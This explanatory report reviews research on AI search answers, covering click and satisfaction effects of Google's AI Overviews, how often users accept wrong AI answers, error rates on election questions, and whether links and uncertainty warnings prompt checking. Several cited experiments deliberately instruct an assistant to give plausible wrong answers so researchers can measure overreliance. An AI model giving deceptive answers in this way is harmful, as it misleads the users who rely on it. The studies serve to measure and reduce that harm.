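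The opposite mistake is to treat every click as a success. A user may click because the Overview did not answer the question, or because it did and made them curious, and without the user's own satisfaction score a researcher has to guess which. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) combines such scores with records of what people did on the page, using data from a controlled study and a commercial search platform.

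Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on this. An Overview turned about 19 in every 100 searches from ones with a click into ones without. Let *a* be the share of those 19 that end well with the Overview, and *b* the share that would have ended well if the user had opened a page instead. If the Overview changes nothing else, the share of all Overview searches that end well changes by

$$\Delta S = 0.19\,(a - b)$$

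If *a* is 90% and *b* is 80%, success rises by about two percentage points, and if the figures are swapped, it falls by about the same amount. The number of clicks doesn't change. Either way, the effect on a person's overall impression would be tiny, especially as fewer than half of their searches have an Overview. A search counts as ending well here if the user was satisfied, whether or not the answer was right.

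Search companies face this problem whenever they test a change. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes SSR, a measure that estimates how many searches ended in good abandonment. In one experiment with a new ranking model, the click measures improved while predicted good abandonment fell. In another, an older click-based measure got worse while predicted good abandonment improved, and nothing in people's longer-term use contradicted that improvement. A team that looked only at clicks might have adopted the first change and rejected the second.

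The researchers checked SSR against the number of sessions per user in 12 experiments, reasoning that satisfied people come back. They acknowledge that agreement between the two measures does not prove that either reflects satisfaction. People may return to a search engine because they like it, because it is their browser's default or because they didn't find the answer the first time. For the same reasons, the steady number of searches in the Google experiment may not reflect satisfaction.

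*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) describes an earlier field experiment at the Washington Post, which tested an AI answer above its own search results in October and November 2024. The answer cited up to five articles. The analysis covers 10,922 readers who had the AI answer and 26,639 who had only the usual results. Both groups searched the same articles, which avoids one difficulty of comparing Google with a chatbot, because neither group had access to better material. The same ambiguity remains, though, because the newspaper's click records alone can't show whether a reader who opened no article had learned enough from the answer or lost interest in the subject.

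*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) uses browsing data from the Pew Research Center and reports that people were more likely to end their session after a page with an Overview than after one without. It is unclear whether these people were satisfied, since they may have found their answer, given up or been interrupted. A researcher could find out by asking a random sample of users immediately after a search whether they had found what they wanted. This would also avoid asking people to sum up two weeks in one number.

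### What does Google say?

Google says it shows AI Overviews when its systems have high confidence in the answer and when an Overview "adds additional benefit beyond what people might already get on Search today" (quoted in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026). If that is right, people should be somewhat less satisfied when the Overviews disappear. The equal ratings are evidence against a large benefit, but the calculation above shows that they are consistent with a modest one on each search.

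Google has also disputed figures on lost clicks. In Pew's 2025 analysis, users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. Google objected that the analysis had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. Part of this objection is reasonable in principle, because the questions that trigger an Overview may be ones where people would click on fewer results anyway, and an observational comparison can't rule that out.

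In Agarwal and Sen's April draft, people who used Google as usual made 0.38 clicks per search with an Overview and 0.63 without, a difference of 40%. Comparing the same kinds of search with the Overview shown and hidden gives a reduction of 38%, so the type of question explains little of the difference in clicks among these users. This makes it unlikely that Overviews merely appear where people were not going to click, though it doesn't show that Pew's sample of searches was representative.

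Google also argues that the remaining clicks are better. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, has called them "higher-quality clicks", arguing that people who click after reading an Overview spend longer on the website and are more ready to buy. If so, fewer clicks could be good for users, because the Overview would save them from visiting pages they would have left at once.

The experiment tested part of this. In an article for the website ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen report that people stayed about as long on the websites they opened, and left quickly about as often, whether Overviews were shown or hidden. PPC Land adds that they were also no more likely to press the back button. To see why this counts against Google's argument, suppose that Overviews only remove clicks. Of the 0.62 clicks per search with Overviews hidden, 0.37 would have happened anyway and 0.25 are extra. The average quality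 of the clicks, *q*, is then

$$q_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{0.37\,q_{\text{kept}} + 0.25\,q_{\text{extra}}}{0.62} \approx 0.6\,q_{\text{kept}} + 0.4\,q_{\text{extra}}$$

If people quickly left 20% of the websites they would have opened anyway and 40% of the extra ones they opened when Overviews were hidden, the overall rate of quick exits would be 28% with Overviews hidden and 20% with them shown. The researchers found no meaningful difference, so the extra visits were probably about as engaged as the others. They did not measure purchases, so they did not test Reid's claim about readiness to buy. A long visit also doesn't prove that the user enjoyed it, since someone may spend three minutes on a page because the answer is at the bottom.

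Google could measure satisfaction more directly than outside researchers can. It can hide AI Overviews from a random share of its users, including people on phones, without asking them to install anything, and it can ask them about a single search as soon as it ends.

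## What do users do when the AI's answer is wrong?

Most people accept the wrong answer, even when they could find the right one in a minute or two. The harm depends on how often the AI is wrong and how well people would have done without it.

### Choosing a delivery vehicle

The clearest example is the car-choice experiment by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. They ran it in spring 2023 with GPT-3.5, which is now very old. They recruited 90 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and asked them to imagine running a delivery service in a city. In each of five tasks, participants chose which of two SUVs had more cargo space relative to its length, with the seats folded down.

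The researchers randomly assigned each person to a search engine built on Bing or to an AI tool that answered from GPT-3.5's training. The AI tool gave no links and treated each query as new. Everyone had to search between one and ten times per task.

The first four tasks used random pairs from eight popular car models. The fifth was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, which the researchers chose because GPT-3.5 tended to get it wrong. GPT-3.5 often gave the 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up, so the roomier of the two cars looked smaller.

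| | AI tool | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 1.6 min | 3.4 min |
| Queries per task | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Right choices, four easy tasks | 95.3% | 92.3% |
| Right choices, hard task | 47% | 93% |
| Rating of the experience (out of 5) | 4.41 | 3.10 |

The gap is statistically significant on the hard task but not on the easy ones. The hard task offered two cars to choose from, and AI users did about as well as they would have by guessing at random.

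The published statistics for the hard task match 24 right answers from 51 AI users and 27 from 29 search users, which leaves ten of the 90 recruits missing. If all ten gave up on the slower search engine, the people who remained in that group may have been unusually persistent. But even if all ten had stayed and chosen the wrong car, 69% of search users would have been right, compared with 47% of AI users.

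Both groups rated their results as highly reliable, with no significant difference, although more than half of the AI users had just received a wrong answer. A company that relied on these ratings would have concluded that the AI tool was as reliable as the search engine and much more pleasant to use.

### One query or four?

On the hard task, the number of queries made a large difference to the AI users' results.

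| Queries sent | Users | Received a right answer | Chose the right car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 or more | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| All | 51 | 24 | 24 |

The last two columns are identical because every user followed the tool's answer. All 27 people who received a wrong answer chose the wrong car, so the true rate at which people accept a wrong answer in this situation is probably at least 89%.

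The answer people received depended on what they typed. Most of the 23 users who sent one query and received a wrong answer had pasted in the question from the task, while most of the seven who received a right answer had put it in their own words. The researchers had set the tool to give the same reply to the same query, so everyone who pasted the question got the same mistake. An ordinary chatbot's replies vary, so some of those users might have received a right answer from one.

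People who sent four or more queries were probably asking for one measurement of one car at a time, since two cars with two measurements each make four questions. This is slower, but it kept them from seeing the error because the model had to produce only one number per reply. The pasted question required it to produce four numbers, work out two ratios and compare them. These users do not seem to have been reacting to a suspicious answer, since Spatharioti and colleagues report that nobody refined a query or looked up a single measurement after receiving a wrong response.

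The participants had little reason to double-check. According to the 2023 preprint by Spatharioti and colleagues, they received $4 with no bonus for right answers. The researchers expect that rewards might change the amount of overreliance but not the difference between the two groups. But the difference might well shrink, because search users were already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. AI users also had no links to open, so they could check an answer only by asking again, like the ChatGPT users who accepted the false conference date.

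### How many hard questions would cancel out the advantage?

The AI tool did slightly better on the easy tasks and much worse on the hard one, so which tool gives more right answers overall depends on the mix. Let *e* be the share of tasks that are hard. The expected accuracy with each tool is

$$A_{\text{AI}} = 0.953(1-e) + 0.47e, \qquad A_{\text{search}} = 0.923(1-e) + 0.93e$$

The two are equal when

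$$0.03(1-e) = 0.46e, \quad\text{so}\quad e = \frac{0.03}{0.49} \approx 0.06$$

AI users make more right choices than search users unless more than about one task in 16 is hard. At that break-even point, about 3% of all AI answers would be wrong answers to hard tasks, because only 27 of the 51 AI users received a wrong answer on the hard task.

The 6% break-even point is uncertain because it depends on the three-point gap on easy tasks, which could be due to chance. If the tools are equally good on easy tasks, traditional search does better overall as soon as there are any hard tasks. If AI search has a ten-point advantage on easy tasks, the break-even point rises to about 18%.

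The calculation also relies on a single hard question, which the researchers picked because the AI tool failed on it. They didn't look for a question that search engines handle badly, such as one where the top result contains a mistake. Search users had an easy task because they often found pages that already compared the two cars. The calculation shows that rare errors can cancel out a small advantage, but it can't tell us how rare errors must be on other questions for the advantage to remain.

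People care about speed as well as accuracy. If a fifth of the tasks were hard, AI users would make about seven more wrong choices than search users over 100 tasks but save about three hours, or roughly 26 minutes for each extra mistake. That trade-off is worthwhile for someone choosing a film but not for someone buying a van.

### Reading an explanation or reading the evidence

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) used the same evidence for both groups, whereas the groups in the car experiment saw different information. The researchers asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false. One true claim was "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and it has more than 13 moons." The claims came from a game in which people use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players, so they were harder than most everyday questions.

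For each claim, the researchers retrieved the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs. One group read these paragraphs, and another read a short explanation, including a verdict, that GPT-3.5 had written from them. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation, compared with 59% for people who saw only the claim. But people took 2.53 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and 1.01 minutes with the explanation.

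GPT-3.5's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The averages combine these claims with the ones it got wrong, so the table separates the two. The first two groups in the table never saw the verdict, so their results show how people did on the same claims without it.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
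| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| AI arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and AI explanation | 87% | 43% |

When GPT-3.5's verdict on a claim was wrong, people who read only its explanation misjudged the claim 65% of the time. People who read the evidence paragraphs themselves got 46% of the same claims wrong, so the explanation added about 19 percentage points of error. In the car experiment, the AI tool added 46 points (53% wrong, compared with 7%). The effect was larger there because the 4Runner's cargo space was easy to find with a search engine, while the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong were also difficult for people who read the evidence.

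This changes the break-even point a great deal. If *w* is the share of AI verdicts that are wrong, the explanation and the paragraphs give equal accuracy when

$$0.08(1-w) = 0.19w, \quad\text{so}\quad w = \frac{0.08}{0.27} \approx 0.30$$

So the AI could be wrong up to about 30% of the time before people would have done better with the paragraphs, compared with about 3% in the car experiment. Both figures are rough, since Si and colleagues had only 16 people in each group. But the difference makes sense, because a wrong AI answer does more harm when people could easily have found the right answer themselves than when they would have struggled anyway.

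People who followed the wrong explanations often wrote that the explanations looked convincing, especially when they quoted the paragraphs, or that they themselves knew nothing about the subject and trusted ChatGPT. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they probably didn't notice anything odd. When people rejected a wrong explanation, about 41% of the time it was because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled as false a claim about the burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes, then listed facts that confirmed it.

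Showing both sides of the argument made people better at rejecting wrong verdicts but worse at accepting right ones. Showing the paragraphs together with the explanation saved no time, at 2.7 minutes per claim, and was not significantly more accurate than showing the paragraphs alone. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 43% with the paragraphs and explanation and 54% with the paragraphs alone, although that gap may be due to chance.

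The paragraphs were also easier to use than a real search engine, since participants didn't have to think of a query or choose a page. But they couldn't search for more information, and for 18.5% of the claims the paragraphs lacked some of the necessary evidence.

### Would people watch a one-minute video to check?

GPT-3.5 made both sets of mistakes. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Bassignana and colleagues, 2026) used a much newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, and deliberately made it give wrong answers. Participants could also check those answers against the source without leaving the page.

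The 917 participants, from the US and UK, answered questions about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. In each of three rounds, they had three questions and three YouTube videos that contained the answers. Some people had only short videos of about a minute or less, and others had longer ones of up to about three and a half minutes. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions:

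- The videos alone.
- The videos and a helpful AI assistant that had access to their content.
- The videos and an assistant that was helpful for two rounds but had instructions to give plausible wrong answers in the third.

In the last round, the deceptive assistant was right only about 10% of the time. People who answered without watching the relevant part of the video were right about 20% of the time. Those who had watched it did much better, scoring only five to nine percentage points below people who had no AI. But people chose whether to watch, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Combining the two groups avoids this problem. For the longer videos, the published figures imply an overall accuracy of roughly 40% with the deceptive assistant and 75% with no AI.

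Average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5 in every condition, so people who received false information were about as sure of their answers as everyone else.

The researchers also recorded what people did before each answer. The table covers the last round.

| Share of answers | Short videos, helpful AI | Short videos, deceptive AI | Long videos, helpful AI | Long videos, deceptive AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
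| Used only the AI | 42.3% | 39.7% | 58.8% | 51.3% |
| Asked the AI, then watched the relevant part | 7.9% | 15.7% | 9.9% | 13.8% |
| Watched the relevant part without the AI | 30.3% | 25.4% | 15.1% | 16.9% |

The second row comes closest to measuring checking, but its total includes answers from people who never asked the AI. When people asked the AI first, they went on to watch the relevant part of short videos for 27% of answers with the deceptive assistant, compared with 15% with the helpful one. For long videos, the figures were 20% and 14%. So some people did notice that something was wrong. Consistent with this, the deceptive assistant saved people less time than the helpful one. Still, in most cases people accepted a false answer when the evidence was in a video next to the chat window.

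The setting exaggerates the danger because no ordinary assistant suddenly becomes wrong nine times out of ten. But it may also understate the danger, because so many wrong answers in a row gave people several chances to become suspicious, whereas a single error among many right answers offers only one. Møller and colleagues also point out that their result depends on the trust people built up during the two helpful rounds.

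### How often are current tools wrong?

Some of the most recent error rates come from testing AI search tools on voting information before the US midterm elections of November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports results for seven tools, including ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test, which took its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. NPR then covered the test in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

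In the October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example by making them miss a deadline. Across all the questions, which also covered candidates and their policies, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information in a third of its answers, Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors. If each tool supplied a similar number of answers, the other five tools made a clear error less than 2% of the time. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that the nonprofit said it had compared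 that interface with Claude's website and found similar answers.

Other tests of voting questions produced very different figures. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) found factual errors in 6.9% of answers from Google's AI and 8.2% from ChatGPT in late 2025. A second round in early 2026 found no factual errors from either tool, although the answers were often incomplete. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study that found almost a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. These figures probably differ largely because the tests define errors differently. An answer that gives the right registration deadline but omits the need for identification could pass one test and fail another. Dates and rules also change as an election approaches, so a correct answer could later become outdated.

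*Measuring Google AI Overviews* has the best recent figures for Google's AI Overviews on a wider range of subjects. The researchers collected Overviews for trending searches in March and April 2026, divided them into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages that the Overview cited. Of these claims, 4.1% conflicted with the cited pages, and another 7.0% were not addressed in the retrieved text. These are not quite error rates, because a claim can be true without support from its source, or can repeat a source that is wrong.

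The rates are also per claim, and an Overview makes several. If one contains ten claims and mistakes occur independently, the chance that at least one conflicts with its source is

$$1 - (1 - 0.041)^{10} \approx 0.34$$

In practice mistakes probably cluster in certain Overviews, which would lower this figure. Many will also concern details that the user doesn't need.

The 13.9% rate for voting questions falls between the break-even points of about 3% and 30%, so it is unclear whether people would do better with traditional search. Voting rules are probably closer to the car task, because a state's election website gives the deadline directly and a search engine will usually list that site. But none of these tests involved voters, so we don't know how many would have acted on a wrong answer or found the right page with a search engine.

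### Why might people check less when errors are rarer?

Checking takes effort, and the effort is wasted when the answer turns out to be right. A check is worthwhile if

$$p\,d\,L > c$$

where *p* is how likely the user thinks the answer is to be wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, *L* is the cost of acting on it and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose that a check takes two minutes and always works. Someone who expects 20% of answers to be wrong should check whenever a mistake would cost more than ten minutes. Someone who expects 2% to be wrong should check only if it would cost more than 100 minutes. As a tool improves, people can therefore reasonably check less.

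The video experiment fits this explanation. With the helpful assistant and long videos, people used only the AI for 36.7% of their answers in the first round, 50.2% in the second and 58.8% in the third. With short videos, the share rose from 22.4% to 42.3%. Tiredness is unlikely to explain much of this, because people without AI watched the relevant parts almost as often in the last round as in the first. But people with the assistant may have needed a round to learn how useful the chat window was. Møller and colleagues also did not vary how often the helpful assistant made mistakes. A direct test would give people assistants with different error rates, such as 2%, 10% and 30%, then plant the same mistake at the end for everyone.

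People can check fewer answers and still make fewer mistakes if the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose the share of wrong answers falls from 20% to 5%, the share of answers people check falls from 50% to 10%, and every check of a wrong answer reveals the error. Users then go from accepting a wrong answer in 0.20 × 0.50 = 10% of cases to doing so in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. They make fewer than half as many mistakes, but they accept 90% of the wrong answers they receive, up from 50%. In an experiment that gives everyone a wrong answer, this would appear as a sharp rise in overreliance.

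The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot. Si and colleagues' participants often caught GPT-3.5's mistakes because it contradicted itself, and a newer model that does this less often gives users fewer clues. People also don't become more careful after mistakes they haven't noticed. In the car experiment, those who had received a wrong answer didn't know to trust the tool less next time.

The greater risk is that error rates vary between subjects in ways users cannot see. Someone who has asked a chatbot hundreds of everyday questions without noticing a mistake may reasonably stop checking its answers. If they then ask when voter registration closes, that experience is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. If it is wrong, they may not find out until they try to vote.

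## Do users check AI answers, and can design make them check?

Most people do not open the sources behind an AI answer. Warnings can make them recheck the answer, but the clearest success came in an experiment where the warnings usually marked real mistakes and asking again usually gave the right answer.

### How often do people open the sources?

The best evidence on everyday searches comes from the Pew Research Center's browsing data. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* covers 900 American adults who let software record their browsing in March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google search pages. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one.

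The 1% figure is approximate because the researchers could not see the exact results pages people saw. They collected the results again on 10 and 11 April, then checked whether the next page each person opened matched one of the first three sources in the Overview. This method misses clicks on a fourth source, or on one that Google had since replaced. It may also count some clicks on ordinary results, if the same page appeared in both places. Even if the true figure were about 3%, source clicks would still be rare.

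In the same data, users clicked a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one, figures that Google disputed. This gap is only a correlation. It remained after the researchers controlled for the length of the query, whether it was a question, whether it had both a noun and a verb, and how often each person tended to click. But two queries of the same form can have very different purposes. Agarwal and Sen hid Overviews from a random group, so their experiment is better evidence of cause and effect.

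Clicks are also an imperfect measure of checking, because someone can compare an Overview with the extracts below it without opening anything.

People also made little use of sources in a user study of chatbots. According to *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), they hovered over ChatGPT's references about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12%, and the rates for the other chatbots were lower. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4, even for chatbots whose references were less accurate.

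People can also ask a chatbot for evidence, but few seem to do so. *Who says that's true?*, a summary by the Israeli university Technion of its own study, reports that every participant talked to the bot but almost none challenged it or asked why it had chosen its sources.

### What happens when people are told to verify?

Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, randomly assigned 96 students at a Chinese vocational college to use GPT-5.3 in ChatGPT, Bing without AI answers, or both in separate browser tabs. They told all of them to check claims and revise their answers where necessary, and used an eye tracker to record where the students looked.

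The students had up to 20 minutes for a task about after-sales rules in online shopping. The task included conflicting or incomplete information. They then had 10 minutes for a similar problem about a different case, using the same tools.

| | GPT-5.3 only | Bing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing time spent on source information | 11.8% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Tried to confirm a claim with a second source | 25.0% | 68.8% | 78.1% |
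| Revised their answer | 31.3% | 59.4% | 78.1% |
| Copied AI text directly | 43.8% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Total time (minutes) | 24.2 | 29.1 | 26.8 |
| Trust (out of 5) | 4.18 | 3.42 | 3.74 |
| Score on the first task | 78.3 | 80.7 | 84.4 |
| Score on the similar new task | 77.0 | 81.7 | 87.0 |

The GPT-5.3 group checked least and trusted its tool most, but it also had fewer ways to check. Participants in this group could not open outside web pages, so they could confirm a claim with a second source only by asking GPT-5.3 for one. Only eight of the 32 did so, despite the instruction to verify. The group also had less source information because the chatbot did not always display any.

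The fairer comparison is between the two groups with web access. Students with both the chatbot and Bing spent more of their viewing time on source information than students with Bing alone. Slightly more of them compared two independent sources (25 against 22 out of 32), though the difference could easily be due to chance. So having a chatbot did not stop students from checking when they had clear instructions to check and a search engine to do it with. People without those instructions might behave differently.

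Students with both tools also scored 5.3 points higher on the new task than those with Bing alone (95% confidence interval roughly 1.5 to 9). They scored 10 points higher than the GPT-5.3 group, but the scoring explains some of that gap. Raters marked accuracy, completeness, source quality and how well students applied their earlier work. Students in the GPT-5.3 group could not open web pages, so they were bound to struggle with source quality. If the four parts counted equally towards a score out of 100, a two-point gap on the five-point scale for source quality would account for the whole 10-point difference.

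Students who looked at sources more and tried to confirm claims did better on the new task, even after Ma and colleagues adjusted for the tools students used and their earlier experience with them. The number of source clicks made no clear difference once the analysis included these other measures. This makes sense, because opening a page doesn't help someone who doesn't compare it with the answer. But the study did not randomly assign how much students checked, so careful students may have been more likely both to check sources and to do well on the task.

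### Do links and warnings change trust?

In an experiment with 4,927 American adults, Li and Aral tested whether links and warnings affect how much people believe an AI answer. In January 2024, they collected nine answers from Google's AI Overviews (then called Search Generative Experience) on topics including gun control, inflation and vaccines. In March and April, they showed the answers to six randomly assigned groups. One group saw them as plain AI answers, and the table compares the other five groups with that one.

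| What people saw | Trust (out of 7) | Willingness to share (out of 7) | Time per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, presented as traditional search | +0.04 | +0.14 | −2.5 seconds |
| AI answer with links to sources | +0.09 | +0.12 | +5.9 seconds |
| AI answer with coloured certainty marks | −0.16 | −0.18 | −5.1 seconds |
| AI answer with an explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 | −1.3 seconds |
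| AI answer with a rating from other users | +0.02 | +0.02 | −1.7 seconds |

Believing that an AI wrote the text made little or no difference to trust. Li and Aral's abstract says that people trust AI search less than traditional search, based on a gap of 0.04 points. But their main analysis treats each person's nine ratings as independent, so it overstates how certain the result is. When they shuffled the group labels at random 500 times, a gap at least as large appeared in 27% of the shuffles, so it could easily be due to chance. The effect on willingness to share is less likely to be due to chance, since one at least as large appeared in only 2.4% of the shuffles.

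The "traditional search" group saw the AI's text in the box where Google shows an extract from a web page, with a statement that no AI had created it. The result therefore does not measure how much people trust a list of links.

Links raised trust by about a tenth of a point, even when one of them was broken or irrelevant. Li and Aral tested this on seven of the nine topics, because Google's own references for the other two were already faulty. They replaced one link in each answer, using a broken or invalid link in five answers and a working link to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each person saw some answers with only good links and some with a bad one. A bad link lowered trust by 0.02 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.05 to a rise of 0.01, which rules out all but a very small loss of trust.

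The likely reason is that few people tried the links. The group with links made only 0.33 more clicks per page than the group without, so even if every extra click was on a link, people clicked only about one link for every three pages. People spent the most time on their first page, but those who had a bad link there trusted that answer no less. Participants were only rating the answers, not using them to make a decision, so they had little reason to open the links. The researchers had also replaced just one link in each answer, so some people may have opened a good one.

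The coloured marks had a larger effect. Green meant that Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or none. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange. Li and Aral conclude that marks lower trust whether they show high or low certainty, but their own estimates suggest otherwise. Let *m* be the effect of mixed marks and *o* the effect of orange marks alone. If each version made up about half of the ratings, then

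$$\frac{m+o}{2} = -0.157, \quad o - m = -0.338, \quad\text{so}\quad m \approx 0.01 \text{ and } o \approx -0.33$$

Mixed marks left trust about the same, and orange marks alone lowered it by a third of a point. The experiment didn't test green marks alone.

Lower trust is useful if people distrust the right claims, and the researchers put the orange marks on statements that conflicted with other web pages. But they asked people about the answer as a whole, not about the marked statements. They also removed the links from these answers, so people who became suspicious had no sources to open, which may be why people spent less time on the page.

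The researchers showed people a made-up percentage of users who had found the information helpful, and this meaningless cue affected trust. People trusted an answer 0.21 points less when the figure was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%, a difference more than twice the effect of adding links.

### Marking the doubtful numbers

People in Spatharioti and colleagues' car experiment accepted every wrong answer they received, so the researchers ran a second experiment to test whether warnings improve decisions. All 120 participants used the same AI tool for three similar tasks. The tool gave one group plain text. For another group it marked reliable numbers in green and doubtful ones in red, and for a third it marked only the doubtful ones.

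The marks were based on the model's own probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or part of a number) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability based on the text so far. The tool marked a measurement red if the model had given the token it wrote a probability of 50% or less. For "47.2", the tool used the probability of "47", and for a number below 1, such as "0.248", it used that of "248".

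On the hard task, which again involved the Toyota 4Runner, 26% of people who saw no marks chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw both colours. If each group had about 40 people, the 95% confidence interval for the gain from both colours runs from roughly 11 to 53 percentage points. The marks clearly helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain, and more than four in ten people who saw them still chose the wrong car.

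The marks worked by prompting people to ask again. On the hard task, 31 people with marks began by asking for the whole comparison at once, and 15 of them sent a meaningful follow-up query. On the previous task, where the answer was right, only 5 of the 24 who began this way did. In the group without marks, 19 people started this way on both tasks, and only two sent a meaningful follow-up on either.

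This task favoured the marks in several ways. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard task, so the first answer was likely to be wrong and asking again would probably produce the right one. They also designed the hard task so that the mistake was likely to have a low probability and be marked red. The mistake was in a number, which is easy to mark, but this kind of marking cannot flag omissions such as a missing warning.

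A token's probability also measures how predictable the text is, which is not the same as whether it is true. If a model could equally well write "about 47" or "roughly 47", the words "about" and "roughly" might each have a probability below 50%. A common misconception can have a high probability because it appears often in the training text. The researchers used GPT-3, already an old model in 2023, because OpenAI did not provide these probabilities for GPT-3.5. They also note that later training on human preferences can make the probabilities a worse guide to accuracy.

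### What must a warning do to help?

A warning has to appear when the answer is wrong, and it has to lead to a second look that finds the right answer. Let *s* be the share of wrong answers that get a warning, *l* the share of those warnings that lead to a second look, and *f* the share of second looks that end with the right answer. The share of wrong answers that users correct because of the warning is then

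$$C = s \times l \times f$$

The car experiment was designed so that a large share of mistakes were marked and a large share of second looks ended with the right answer. Among people who had asked for the whole comparison at once, about 48% of marked mistakes got a second look. If a real tool marked 60% of its mistakes, and 70% of second looks ended with the right answer, people who looked again at the same rate would correct only about 20% of all mistakes (0.60 × 0.48 × 0.70).

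False alarms matter too, because people stop reacting to warnings that are usually wrong. If *w* is the share of answers that are wrong and *a* is the share of right answers that get a warning anyway, the chance that a marked answer is really wrong is

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{marked}) = \frac{w\,s}{w\,s + (1-w)\,a}$$

Suppose a tool marks 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If 5% of its answers are wrong, about 30% of the marked answers are wrong. If the model improves until only 1% of its answers are wrong, the share of marked answers that are wrong falls to about 7%, and a user who checks every marked answer will find nothing wrong about 13 times out of 14. So as a model improves, its warning system must become more accurate for the warnings to remain useful.

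*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a larger experiment on warnings, had much less encouraging results. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often, but no better at detecting its mistakes. They may have taken the unmarked words as confirmed. Uncertainty cues about whole relations in the answer, rather than single tokens, made people click on fewer links and do fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the AI's account of its own uncertainty instead of checking elsewhere.

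The results differ from those of the car experiment, where people also saw marks based on single tokens. But those marks appeared only on measurements, so people knew exactly what to ask about next, and the tool could give them the right figure.

Mei, Liu and Zhuang (2026), in *U-Lens*, tested a tool designed to help people act on warnings about uncertain passages in AI answers. It groups these passages, puts the most important ones first, and gives each one context and options for what to do about it. Eighteen people used both this tool and one that showed only confidence cues. They checked answers more efficiently with U-Lens and found the work less demanding. The study is small, but it supports the idea that people need help acting on a warning as well as noticing it.

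*PaperTrail* (2026) summarises earlier experiments suggesting that explanations make people accept more answers, right or wrong, while sources they can check help them reject wrong ones. Token-level warnings and withholding the direct answer reduced overreliance, but they often slowed people down and did not reliably help them accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

The benefit of sources in those experiments is consistent with Li and Aral's finding on broken links, because links can raise the trust of people who never open them and still help those who do. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) concludes that the best way to present sources is still unclear, and notes that most studies use general-knowledge questions instead of the personal ones people bring to chatbots.

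### An assistant that asks questions instead of answering

Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, tried to teach people to check for themselves. They gave each of 261 people one of three health questions: whether antioxidants help with female infertility, melatonin with jet lag, or traction with lower back pain. The correct answers, yes for melatonin and no for the other two, came from medical reviews by the research organisation Cochrane.

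The researchers randomly assigned people to a page of ordinary links, the same kind of page with an AI Overview on top, or a page with the Overview and a chat assistant. They instructed the model behind the Overview, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to give the wrong answer to the health question. The assistant ran on the same model. It asked people how they would judge a source and suggested strategies such as lateral reading (leaving a page to see what other sources say about it), but it did not answer the health question.

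The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows above it.

| | Links only | Wrong Overview | Wrong Overview and assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Confidence (out of 7) | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |
| Queries per person | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Results opened, among people who opened any | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.62 |
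| Results opened, among everyone | 1.70 | 1.21 | 0.69 |

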